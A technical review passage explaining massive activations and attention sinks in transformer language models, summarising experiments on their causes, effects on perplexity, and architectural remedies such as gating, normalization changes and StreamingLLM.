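The affected dimensions are the same for every input but differ between models, apparently by chance. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) compared three versions of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model with different random seeds. The three dimensions with the largest values were different in each version. However, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B share dimension 2070, which led Sun, Chen and colleagues to suggest that Mixtral was a further-trained version of Mistral 7B.

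*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* tested whether massive activations were the same as outlier dimensions by applying the definition from *LLM.int8()* to Llama 2 7B and 13B. It found 10 outlier dimensions in the first model and 25 in the second, none of which contained massive activations. Overlap is unlikely because an outlier dimension must be large at 6% of tokens or more, while massive activations occur at only a few tokens, but both can make a quantized model much less accurate.

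### Constants that the model depends on

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what massive activations do by changing them in the layer where they first appear and letting the rest of the model run normally. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests.

| Change | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
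| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

With its massive activations set to zero, the model did no better than random guessing, which would score about 40% on these tests. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect.

The last row of the table shows that the model depends on these values but doesn't use them to store anything about the text. The largest value in Llama 2 7B varied by only about 5% across 100 texts, and replacing it with its average did no harm. In this respect, massive activations resemble bias terms, which are learned constants that a layer adds regardless of its input, like the b in y = Wx + b.

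The constant reaches other tokens through attention. After the huge values appear, most heads attend mainly to the tokens that have them. If C is the set of those tokens, the attention output at token k splits into two sums:

output at k = Σ(i in C) pᵢvᵢ + Σ(i not in C) pᵢvᵢ

Here pᵢ is the attention weight on token i, and vᵢ is its value vector. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the first sum was nearly the same at every position and for every prompt they tried. Attention therefore adds almost the same vector to every token, as a bias term would, although nobody designed it to do this.

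### Giving GPT-2 a bias of its own

If models produce massive activations because attention lacks a bias, adding one should make them unnecessary. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by giving every attention head in GPT-2 an extra key k′ and an extra value v′, which don't come from any token:

Attention(Q, K, V; k′, v′) = softmax(Q [Kᵀ k′] / √d) [V; v′ᵀ]

Both are ordinary learned parameters. A head can attend to k′ as if it were another token and always gets v′ in return.

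They trained this model alongside a standard GPT-2 and a third version with a learned extra token at the start of every text. All three trained on about 2 billion tokens and reached the same score of 3.04, which the paper calls perplexity but is almost certainly the loss (the perplexity would then be about 21). Massive activations appeared in the standard model and the one with the extra token, but not in the one with explicit biases. Most of that model's attention went to the new keys instead.

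Three other kinds of bias did not prevent massive activations. One used the same design but fixed k′ and v′ at zero, which lets a head attend to nothing. Kaul and colleagues used a similar softmax but also had to change the optimizer to remove the extreme values at the first token.

The experiment shows that attention's need for a constant can cause massive activations in a small GPT-2. It doesn't explain how a model makes a value 10,000 times larger than its neighbours in a single layer.

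### A feed-forward block that squares its input

Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out that step in the Llama and Qwen models. They count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks. Block 4 adds the huge values to the residual stream, and block 62 cancels them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The blocks in between typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to the affected dimensions, so the values stay almost unchanged. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, block 14 adds the values and blocks 70 and 72 remove them.

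Blocks 4 and 62 are both feed-forward blocks. Like most current models, Llama 2 uses a gated design called SwiGLU:

F(h) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

Here h is the normalized input, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative numbers to nearly zero. For example, SiLU(5) is about 4.97 and SiLU(−5) is about −0.03.

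Each hidden unit therefore multiplies two weighted sums of the same input. If both sums use nearly the same weights, the result is close to a square. Block 4 contains units like this, and W_down passes their output to dimensions 1415 and 2533 with unusually large weights. If s is the direction these units respond to, as a vector of length 1, the block's output in an affected dimension k is roughly:

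F(h)ₖ ≈ λₖ (s · h)² = λₖ × d × cos²θ

Here λₖ is the gain for that dimension, which is the one large eigenvalue of the matrix that describes how the block combines pairs of inputs. The angle between s and h is θ, and d is the number of dimensions, which appears because RMSNorm gives h a length of √d. The last line of the paper's derivation prints the expression as λ√d cos θ, which leaves out the square.

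The square makes the block very selective. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with s, so d × cos²θ is about 1. A vector at 60° to s has a cosine of 0.5, so d × cos²θ is 1,024. Without the square, the output for the second vector would be only 32 times larger than for the first.

The affected dimensions share nearly the same direction s and differ mainly in gain, so they become huge at the same tokens and always in about the same proportions.

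### Why the first token triggers the block

The first token attends only to itself, so its attention output is its own normalized vector multiplied by a fixed matrix. In the early layers, this matrix turns almost any token's vector towards s. At later positions, attention mixes in other tokens, so it doesn't reliably push the vector towards s.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry in the first position. In Llama 2 7B, 99.65% of the 32,000 tokens produced massive activations there, and in Qwen2.5 7B about 98.4% did. The same tokens rarely produced them at later positions, so the effect comes from the position rather than the token's meaning.

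The exceptions, 113 tokens in Llama 2 7B and 300 in Llama 3 8B, are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their embeddings are still close to their random starting values, and probably lack something that trained embeddings share and the fixed matrix relies on. But at least 256 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B must trigger the block anyway, because Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 such tokens in that model and there are only 300 exceptions.

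Periods and line breaks develop massive activations in a similar way to the first token. Their embeddings align with the learned scales in the early RMSNorm layers, so normalization makes them unusually large. Several early heads then attend mostly to the token itself, as they must at the first position.

### What the next block receives

Every later block receives a normalized copy of the stream, in which the huge values are much smaller. Suppose that a vector with 4,096 dimensions contains one value of 2,000, one of 1,000 and 4,094 values of 0.2. Its root mean square is:

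√((2,000² + 1,000² + 4,094 × 0.2²) / 4,096) ≈ 34.9

Dividing by 34.9 turns 2,000 into about 57, 1,000 into about 29, and each 0.2 into about 0.006. No value can exceed √4,096, or 64, after the division, however large it was before.

The 4,094 ordinary values, which held everything specific to the token, end up close to zero. Two tokens with different meanings but the same pair of huge values therefore give the next block nearly identical inputs. In Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarity between such tokens rises to almost 1 after block 4. Their attention keys and values are then nearly constant too, which explains how a few large numbers can act as a bias in attention.

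If both huge values were twice as large, the block would still receive 57 and 29. That may be why the largest activation can be about 1,300 in one model and 7,000 in another without obviously affecting the model's quality.

### Two later accounts of the same step

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, reached a similar conclusion from Qwen3-4B. They found that massive activations first appear in layer 7, about the same depth as in Qwen3 8B. They attribute these activations partly to the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block. Its learned scales are largest in dimensions where the first token already has much of its magnitude, so the first token enters the feed-forward block with a larger magnitude than the other tokens. The feed-forward block then does most of the amplification.

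The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly divide the same calculation differently. Sun, Canziani and colleagues left the learned scales out of their formula because the scales can be merged into the next weight matrix without changing the result.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, raise a more serious objection to the quadratic formula, which assumes that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged. They compared the vectors before and after SiLU in six models and found that they were nearly the same only in Llama 2 7B, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the similarity was 0.23.

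Their own explanation doesn't need this assumption. In Llama 3.2 1B, the first token's input to the critical block had a value of 8.8 in dimension 894, while every other dimension was below 2. Other tokens had values between about −0.8 and 1.0 in that dimension. If a single input dimension has a large value x, the block's output approaches:

F(h) ≈ x² × y*

The vector y* depends only on the weights. SiLU switches off every hidden unit whose gate weight has the opposite sign to x, and the remaining units multiply x by x. For dimension 894, one of the 8,192 hidden units accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared coefficients that determine y*, and that unit writes almost entirely to a few output dimensions.

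Mao and colleagues then fed the block random numbers. Massive activations appeared when they put the largest number in dimension 894, but not when they put it in dimension 0 or 1742. They found a dimension that triggers massive activations in all six models, although in three of them the value has to be strongly negative.

A further experiment replaced the first token's value of 8.8 in dimension 894 with other numbers and measured how much attention the token received in the next layer. The token's share stayed near 89% for every value down to −2.5, and fell to about 46% only at −7.5 and below. This suggests that the block does not need a large value in dimension 894, since the share stayed high even at zero. The first token's other dimensions probably contribute too, as expected if the block responds to a direction s that lies mostly, but not entirely, along one dimension.

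Neither paper explains why training settles on a particular dimension.

### Super weights

One hidden unit can produce nearly all of a massive activation, so a single entry in W_down can be responsible for it. Yu and colleagues called such entries "super weights" in 2024, and removing them can ruin a model's performance. Some models send each token to only some of several feed-forward networks. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have traced massive activations in these models to a few of the networks, which they call "super experts". The paper also finds massive activations in models that combine standard attention with linear attention, a variant that needs less computation.

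A large weight is not necessarily a super weight. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) found that zeroing super weights severely damages OLMo, but zeroing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 9B has no effect, even though Qwen's largest weights reach 1.20, compared with 0.83 in the one-billion-parameter OLMo model.

However, the tests differed, because the researchers used positions in OLMo that Yu and colleagues had found by following activation spikes, but picked positions in the other two models by size. The result for Qwen also fits Mao and colleagues' finding that three hidden units together produce the massive activations in that model, so removing the weights of one might not be enough. Gemma 2 9B is unaffected because it works almost as well without its massive activations.

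### Changing the normalization and the feed-forward block

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design at a time to find out which parts cause massive activations. The last column gives the share of attention heads in which one early token receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

| Design | Perplexity | Largest activation | Heads with a sink |
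|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (pre-norm, SwiGLU) | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| **Feed-forward block** | | | |
| Ungated, with GeLU | 10.1 | 3,369 | 69.3% |
| Single linear layer | 12.5 | 688 | 58.9% |
| Replaced by attention | 10.8 | 637 | 73.9% |
| **Normalization** | | | |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 520 | 44.7% |
| Sandwich, query-key variant | 10.0 | 92 | 42.0% |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 153 | 61.0% |

The feed-forward results show that SwiGLU is good at producing massive activations but isn't essential for them. The older GeLU design, which has no gate, produces them almost as well. Even a model made only of attention blocks reaches an activation of 637, though the value builds up over several layers.

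Changing the normalization had a much larger effect without increasing perplexity. Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm at the end of each block, which limits how much the block can add to the stream. The query-key variant normalizes only the queries and keys instead of the block's input, which almost eliminates the huge values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that massive activations serve mainly to influence queries and keys.

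DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that squashes each dimension separately. A huge value in one dimension then can't shrink the others, so it no longer turns different tokens into the same vector. The model stops producing massive activations but has more attention sinks than it did with RMSNorm.

The paper gives one result per design, so perplexity differences of 0.1 or 0.2 may be due to chance. The drop from 3,818 to about 100 is far too large to be due to chance. It is good evidence that massive activations depend on pre-norm and that a 7-billion-parameter model can work without them.

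*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) comes to a different conclusion. It tested whether massive activations appear because the residual stream has to hold both intermediate results and the final answer. Models with 160 and 290 million parameters were given a separate, protected channel for the answer, and massive activations appeared there too, in a fixed dimension at the first token. Pressure to keep the channel sparse made them larger. The paper takes this as a sign that massive activations have a function. That is compatible with the normalization results, since a model can use something other than a large constant when its design doesn't reward one.

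### Models that hardly need them

Setting massive activations to zero ruined both models that Sun, Chen and colleagues tested. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on many more and got very different results. These are perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Original | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
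| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | About 26 million |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Setting the massive activations to their average values did almost no harm in any of these models, so they act as constants in all of them. But only some of the models depend on these constants. Size doesn't explain the difference, and neither does model family, since Gemma 3 4B depends on them heavily and Gemma 3 12B doesn't.

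Owen and colleagues noticed that zeroing the values tends to do the most damage in models where they appear within a few layers and then stay constant. In Falcon 2 11B, where zeroing does little harm, the values grow in several steps. The researchers zeroed them only in the layer where they first appeared, so in some of the harmless cases the model may simply have rebuilt them in later layers. Zeroing them in every layer would show whether these models need them.

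The usual positions did not hold for every model. In Falcon 7B and two Gemma 3 models, ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold" had massive activations. Three older Gemma models had none unless the text began with the special token that marks its start.

### What sets their size

Training settings can change the size of massive activations severalfold with little effect on the model's quality. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues turned off weight decay, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, while perplexity rose only from 10.1 to 10.4. Training on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion lowered the largest activation to 1,848.

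McClendon and colleagues studied this in a model with 51 million parameters, where massive activations grow early in training and later stop growing or shrink. They explain the peak as a balance between the gradients, which enlarge the weights behind the huge values, and weight decay, which shrinks those weights. As the values grow, decay catches up. When they varied the decay coefficient λ, the peak followed roughly:

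peak size ∝ λ^(−1/2)

Four times as much weight decay therefore halves the peak. Without any decay, the values didn't peak during the run.

They also took a model near its peak and continued training it with and without weight decay. The median activation kept rising without decay and fell by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate. The massive activation was noisier and levelled off instead of falling, so this test is stronger evidence about activations in general than about the largest one.

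The same work supports a second possible function, which Chen and colleagues proposed earlier in 2026. Many later tokens attend to the first token, so during training it collects gradients from all of them. RMSNorm limits how much of this passes through:

‖gradient at x‖ ≤ constant × ‖gradient after RMSNorm‖ / RMS(x)

Doubling a token's vector doesn't change what the next block receives, but it halves this limit. Huge values could therefore prevent excessively large updates to the first token. When Chen and colleagues weakened the gradients that flow through the value vectors, massive activations largely disappeared, but the sinks remained.

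McClendon and colleagues tested the formula by removing large values one at a time. The gradient multiplied by RMS(x) stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, as the formula predicts. But removing the largest value changed RMS(x) by only about 5%, because this small model has many other large values. The token's overall size limits the gradient, and no single dimension has a special role.

### Remedies and released models

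Owen and colleagues trained Llama-style models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens to compare several ways of preventing massive activations. One method, Target Variance Rescaling, rescales the weights during training to keep their spread near a fixed value.

| Method | Largest activation | Median | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3% |
| Explicit attention biases | 1,512 | 3.1 | 49.6% |
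| DynamicTanh | 47 | 1.8 | 49.9% |
| Variance rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5% |
| Biases and rescaling | 158 | 0.7 | 52.0% |
| DynamicTanh and rescaling | 45 | 1.3 | 50.3% |

The explicit biases that had worked in GPT-2 failed here. Attention went to the extra key in layers 3 to 6 and then returned to the token that marks the start of the text. In GPT-2, Owen and colleagues confirmed that the biases reduce massive activations, but the model did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The original experiment had not revealed this difference because the loss was equal.

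The table also shows a weakness in the definition. Variance rescaling cut the largest value to about a sixth, but it still counts as massive because the median fell too. With explicit biases, the largest value grew slightly but would no longer qualify, because it is only about 490 times the median.

Shi and colleagues propose a mask called WeMask for models that have already been trained. Before each later attention block, it blanks out the first token's dimensions that have the largest RMSNorm scales. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, masking a tenth of the dimensions raised average accuracy on five tests from 64.4% to 64.9%, a gain too small to matter much. Masking all of them lowered accuracy to 37.9%.

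Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo 2 7B, the clearest example of a released model without them. An earlier OLMo model had them and depended on them, since zeroing them raised its perplexity from 7 to more than 15,000. OLMo 2 normalizes the output of each block as well as the queries and keys, much like the most effective design in the 7-billion-parameter experiments. Its developers made this change to keep training stable, not to remove massive activations, and they changed many other things at the same time.

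Extra normalization does not always prevent massive activations. Gemma 3 normalizes both the input and the output of each block, but its activations can exceed about 65,500, the largest number that the common 16-bit format float16 can hold. Those activations become infinite when people run or fine-tune the model in that format. The developer Daniel Han traced the problem to the normalization at the end of the block, whose output was extremely large. RMSNorm limits a vector's length but then multiplies the vector by learned scales, so a block with large scales can still add huge values to the residual stream.

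Massive activations also make it harder to train models at low numerical precision. Sun, Canziani and colleagues cite them as a complication in 4-bit pretraining and list methods that try to prevent extreme values from forming, including TWEO, which is meant to make 8-bit training possible. Adding a gate to each attention head also limits the largest activation to about 200 and removes most attention sinks.

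## Attention sinks on the first token

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of a model's attention regardless of the token's meaning. In 2023, researchers found that some language models fail when they can no longer attend to the first few tokens of the text. Researchers have since debated whether sinks are a defect of the attention formula or serve a purpose, and have tested several formulas that make sinks unnecessary.

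### Deleting the first four tokens

While a model generates text, it caches the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. The cache grows with the text, and one way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tested this on Llama 2 13B with a book of 65,000 tokens.

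| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Most recent 1,024 | 5,158.07 |
| First 4 and most recent 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks and most recent 1,020 | 5.60 |

Without the first four tokens, the model could hardly predict anything, even though those tokens were usually thousands of words away. Replacing them with line breaks worked almost as well as keeping them, so the model needed tokens in those positions regardless of their meaning.

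On a longer text, removing the first tokens raised the perplexity of Llama 2 7B from 9.59 to 3,360, but that of Falcon 7B only from 12.12 to 17.90. Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping the first four tokens. Llama 2 7B needed several, but one worked about as well as four in Falcon 7B, MPT-7B and Pythia 12B. The researchers suspect that some models use several sinks because their training texts didn't all start with the same token. Llama 2's developers added a start marker before cutting the text into chunks, so most chunks began with some other token.

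Their remedy, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens and a moving window of recent ones, and numbers tokens by their place in the cache. If the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 and the model is processing token 9, it gives these eight tokens positions 0 to 7. Perplexity stayed stable over 4 million tokens, and the model processed each token up to 22.2 times faster than when it recomputed the whole window. In a continuous stream of school science questions, the chat version of Llama 2 70B got 91.4% right with StreamingLLM and 0.1% with recent tokens alone. NVIDIA and Hugging Face have added the method to their software for running models. The model still loses everything between the first four tokens and the window, so StreamingLLM doesn't extend its memory.

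### A head with nothing to fetch

Some attention heads are useful only occasionally. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the special token that marks the start of the text. The start token has the smallest value vector of those they measured and the apostrophe has the largest, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

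The head needs somewhere to put its attention because softmax weights always add up to 1. Suppose that the first token has a score of 4, four ordinary tokens have scores of −2, and an apostrophe, if there is one, has a score of 8. Softmax gives these weights:

| Situation | First token | Each ordinary token | Apostrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No apostrophe | 99.0% | 0.25% | – |
| Apostrophe present | 1.8% | Less than 0.01% | 98.2% |
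| No apostrophe, first token deleted | – | 25% | – |

The last row shows why deleting the first token can be harmful. The ordinary tokens' scores are still −2, but their weights are 100 times larger, so the head now adds the average of four irrelevant tokens to the stream. If this happens in most heads of most layers, the model receives mostly noise. Llama 2 7B attends heavily to the first token in every head after its first two layers.

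Xiao and colleagues argue that the first token becomes a sink because every later token can attend to it. A token in the middle of the text is visible only to the tokens after it, so training has fewer opportunities to turn it into a sink.

### Where sinks form

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced the usual measure of sinks. For each head, they average the weight that all T positions in a text give to the first token:

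α = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T) / T

A head has a sink if α, its average attention to the first token, is above 0.3. The sink ratio is the share of heads that have one. On texts of 64 tokens, the ratio was 92% for Llama 2 7B and 99% for Llama 3 8B, and it stayed above 90% in both when the text was random tokens. Even a Pythia model with 14 million parameters had sinks. Fine-tuning a model for chat changed the ratio little. The figures depend on the threshold and the length of the text, so they are comparable only within one study.

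Gu and colleagues then trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters excluding embeddings, to find out when sinks appear. Sinks formed between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps, but didn't form when there was too little training data. They formed with all six position-encoding setups, including one with no position encoding. A model without position encoding can still identify the first token because the causal mask lets that token attend only to itself.

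Changing the training text can move a sink to another position. When the researchers replaced the first token of every training text with a random one, the sink stayed on the first token and became stronger. When they replaced the first two, it moved to the second token. When they always put the same token in second or third place, the sink formed on that token. The first position is therefore the default, but a model can learn to use any early token that is reliably present and carries little information.

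In Llama 3 8B, the sink's key gets high attention scores because it points in nearly the same direction as most queries, even though it is shorter than the keys of other tokens. Massive activations help by making that key almost the same for every text.

### Ways of doing nothing

The view that sinks are a defect goes back to work on quantization. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) found that more than 97% of BERT's extreme values occurred at separator tokens, periods and commas. The associated heads put nearly all their attention on these tokens, whose value vectors were close to zero. The researchers concluded that the heads were learning to leave the residual stream unchanged, and that the extreme values were a side effect.

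They attribute the side effect to softmax never giving a weight of exactly zero. When a sink already has most of the attention, cutting the other weights to a tenth requires widening the gap in scores by about 2.3, and cutting them to zero would require an infinite gap. Training therefore always favors a wider gap, at least slightly. Because normalization limits the size of the attention block's inputs, an earlier feed-forward block has to produce enormous values to make the gap wide enough.

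Gu and colleagues tested directly whether sinks carry any information. They gave each head an extra key, an extra value or both, extending the earlier GPT-2 experiment with explicit attention biases:

| Attention | Sink ratio, extra key | Sink ratio, first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Learned key and value | 72.8% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0% | 3.72 |
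| Learned value only | – | 17.5% | 3.73 |

When the researchers added an extra key, the sink moved to it, even if the key's value was zero. A sink therefore works like a bias in the keys, since it can absorb attention without contributing to the output. When they instead gave the extra key a large fixed value, most of the attention moved back to the first token, presumably because the heads could no longer use the extra key without changing their output.

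They also replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 regardless of the others. The sink ratio fell to 0.4%, with a loss of 3.70. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, so that they added up to 1 again, the ratio rose to 30.2%. This is strong evidence that the requirement to add up to 1 causes sinks. In a model with a billion parameters, sigmoid attention lowered the ratio from 45.1% to 2.5%, with a slightly higher loss (3.10 instead of 3.07).

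*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) also proves that sinks are necessary for one kind of task. The model reads a sequence containing one trigger token. At the trigger, it must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token, and everywhere else it must output zero, much like the apostrophe head.

A single softmax layer that solves this task with small enough error must put nearly all its attention on the start token at every position except the trigger. If it gave substantial weight to ordinary tokens at an ordinary position, the output there could be zero only if their value vectors were close to zero. But the layer uses those same value vectors to compute averages at the trigger, where two different tokens must lead to two different averages. If the vectors were close to zero, the averages would be too similar. For models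 with several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one position.

Ran-Milo also constructs a ReLU attention model that solves the task perfectly with no sink. ReLU attention turns negative scores into weights of exactly zero and doesn't require the weights to add up to 1. The proof covers only this task and models made of attention layers. It shows that softmax attention can require a sink, but not that ordinary text requires as many sinks as language models have.

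### Protection against over-mixing

All of this explains how a head switches itself off, but not why so many heads should be off most of the time. Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks protect a model from mixing its tokens too much. Every attention block adds a blend of other tokens to each token, and after many layers the vectors can become too similar to tell apart. They describe the risk with an upper limit on how far a small change to token i can affect the final vector of token j:

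effect of i on j ≤ Cᴸ × Σ (ā₁ × ā₂ × … × ā_L)

L is the number of layers, and C limits how much one layer can amplify a change. The sum runs over all paths from i to j that visit one token per layer. Each ā is the total attention along one step, plus a term for the residual stream when the path stays at the same token. A path with three steps of 0.5 contributes 0.125, and one with three steps of 0.05 contributes about 0.0001. Attention that goes to a sink leaves less for the other paths, so changes spread less.

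The formula suggests that larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more sinks, and Barbero and colleagues found both. They counted a head only if it gave the start token more than 80% of its attention:

| Model | Layers | Heads | Share of heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% |

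They also trained models with 120 million parameters on the same amount of text, cut into pieces of different lengths. The models trained on 128-token pieces had almost no sinks and those trained on longer pieces had many, although their losses were similar.

In their most direct test, they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, and the change spread much further through the other tokens when they removed the start token. But removing the start token breaks a model that was trained with it. In their own small models, trained with a start token always in first place, deleting it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The Gemma test therefore compares a working model with a damaged one, and more mixing may be one symptom of the damage. The trend with size isn't universal either. Among the five families that Gu and colleagues compared, only Pythia had clearly more sinks in its larger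 models.

### Short contexts and head size

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the role of text length in their 7-billion-parameter models and reached a different conclusion. They changed which positions in a text counted towards the training loss:

| Positions that count | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
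| 1 to 4,096 (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Making the longest texts 16 times longer hardly changed the sink ratio, but leaving out the early positions made it collapse. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help a model make short-range predictions. Apart from the sink, heads that have one attend mostly to nearby tokens, and the sink lets them ignore unhelpful distant text.

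The models trained only at distant positions had the fewest sinks, and two of them matched the standard model's perplexity of 10.1. If sinks were necessary to keep long texts from mixing too much, these models should have had the most. Sinks may still reduce mixing, but a model evidently has other ways to handle long texts. The increase in sinks that Barbero and colleagues found between very short and longer texts might be specific to small models with little training, because the 7-billion-parameter model had plenty of sinks even with 256 positions.

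The last column also adds to the evidence that massive activations and sinks are separate. Changes to normalization had removed the massive activations and kept the sinks, but here, in three of the models, most of the sinks disappeared while the activations became roughly ten times larger.

The size of the attention heads matters too. Sun, Canziani and colleagues kept 32 heads per layer and changed the number of dimensions in each:

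| Dimensions per head | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 (standard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink ratio | 4.1% | 9.8% | 27.9% | 37.7% | 46.0% |
| Perplexity | 11.3 | 10.8 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.1 |

Their explanation is that a head can score the sink much higher than everything else only if the sink's key points in a different direction from the other keys, and a larger head has more room for that. Smaller heads also made the models worse, which could have reduced the sinks by itself. A second experiment is more informative because it kept the total number of dimensions the same. With 512 heads of 8 dimensions, the sink ratio was 11.0% and the perplexity was 10.7. With 16 heads of 256 dimensions, the sink ratio was 52.1%, higher than the standard model's at the same perplexity of 10.1.

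In the standard design, more sinks often accompany better training. Doubling the training text to 200 billion tokens raised the sink ratio to 63.3% and lowered perplexity to 9.5, while badly chosen learning rates reduced the sink ratio. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore treat the ratio as a rough sign of healthy training. But when Gu and colleagues increased weight decay, the ratio rose from 18.2% to 41.1% and the model's loss got worse.

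### A sink as a gate

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also describe sinks as an implicit gate, and a short calculation shows why this fits. Let s be the sink's score and x₁ to xₙ the scores of the other tokens. If the sink's value vector is zero, the head's output is:

output = g × (ordinary attention over the other tokens)

g = S / (eˢ + S), where S = eˣ¹ + eˣ² + … + eˣⁿ

The factor g lies between 0 and 1 and scales the head's whole output. In the apostrophe example, g is about 0.01 without an apostrophe and 0.98 with one. The sink controls how much the head contributes, but not how it divides its remaining attention between near and distant tokens.

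If sinks are a substitute for a gate, a model with a real gate shouldn't need them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues multiplied the attention output by learned gates between 0 and 1 and varied what the gates depended on. The table gives the sink ratio, with perplexity in brackets:

| The gate depends on | One gate per dimension | One gate per head | One gate for all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token's current vector | 4.5% (10.0) | 6.4% (10.1) | 31.2% (10.2) |
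| Nothing (a learned constant) | 42.2% (10.1) | 41.3% (10.1) | 44.3% (10.2) |

The standard model had a sink ratio of 46.0% and a perplexity of 10.1. Gates removed most of the sinks only if each head had its own gate and that gate could respond to the current context. Gates that depended only on the token's position left the ratio at 41.1%, and gates that depended only on its original embedding left it at 31.1%.

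This experiment is the best available evidence on what attention sinks are for. They let each head vary how much it contributes at each token, and the model stops using them when it has a direct way to do this. The experiment also settles much of the dispute over whether sinks are a defect. Switching heads off is useful, but using the first token to do it is a workaround that a model can do without, with no measurable increase in perplexity.

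### Losing count of a repeated word

The mechanism behind sinks can also fail in ordinary use. A model asked to repeat one word over and over may do so for a while and then write unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to the way models identify the first token.

Llama 2 gives the first token a massive activation because that token can attend only to itself. A long run of one word looks almost the same to the first attention layer, because an average of identical value vectors is the same vector whatever the weights are:

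0.2v + 0.3v + 0.5v = v

As a run of one repeated word gets longer, the text before it receives a smaller share of the attention. Yona and colleagues proved that the last copy's vector approaches the vector the word would have if it stood alone at the start. In Llama 2, this convergence was already clear at 500 repetitions. The copies then develop massive activations and draw heavy attention, as if each were the first token.

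To confirm the cause, the researchers switched off the responsible feed-forward units, and the abnormally large vectors shrank at both the first token and the repeated ones. They report a targeted correction that stops the failure without harming the model's other abilities. They also found that text without exact repetition can cause the same failure, so a filter that checks only for repeated words would miss some cases.

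Gu and colleagues had already found that when a text consisted of a single repeated token, the sink ratio for the first position fell from 92% to 0% in Llama 2 7B, because the identical copies shared the attention. In GPT-2 XL it fell only from 77% to 62%. GPT-2 adds a different position vector to each token's embedding, so the copies aren't identical, which probably explains the difference.

### Changing the softmax

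Developers can give heads another way to do nothing by changing the sink's score s or by adding a separate gate:

| Design | What switches the head off |
|---|---|
| Standard attention | The first token, with s = q · k₁ / √d |
| Dedicated sink token | A learned token at the start of every text, with s = q · k* / √d |
| Softmax with 1 added | A constant, s = 0 |
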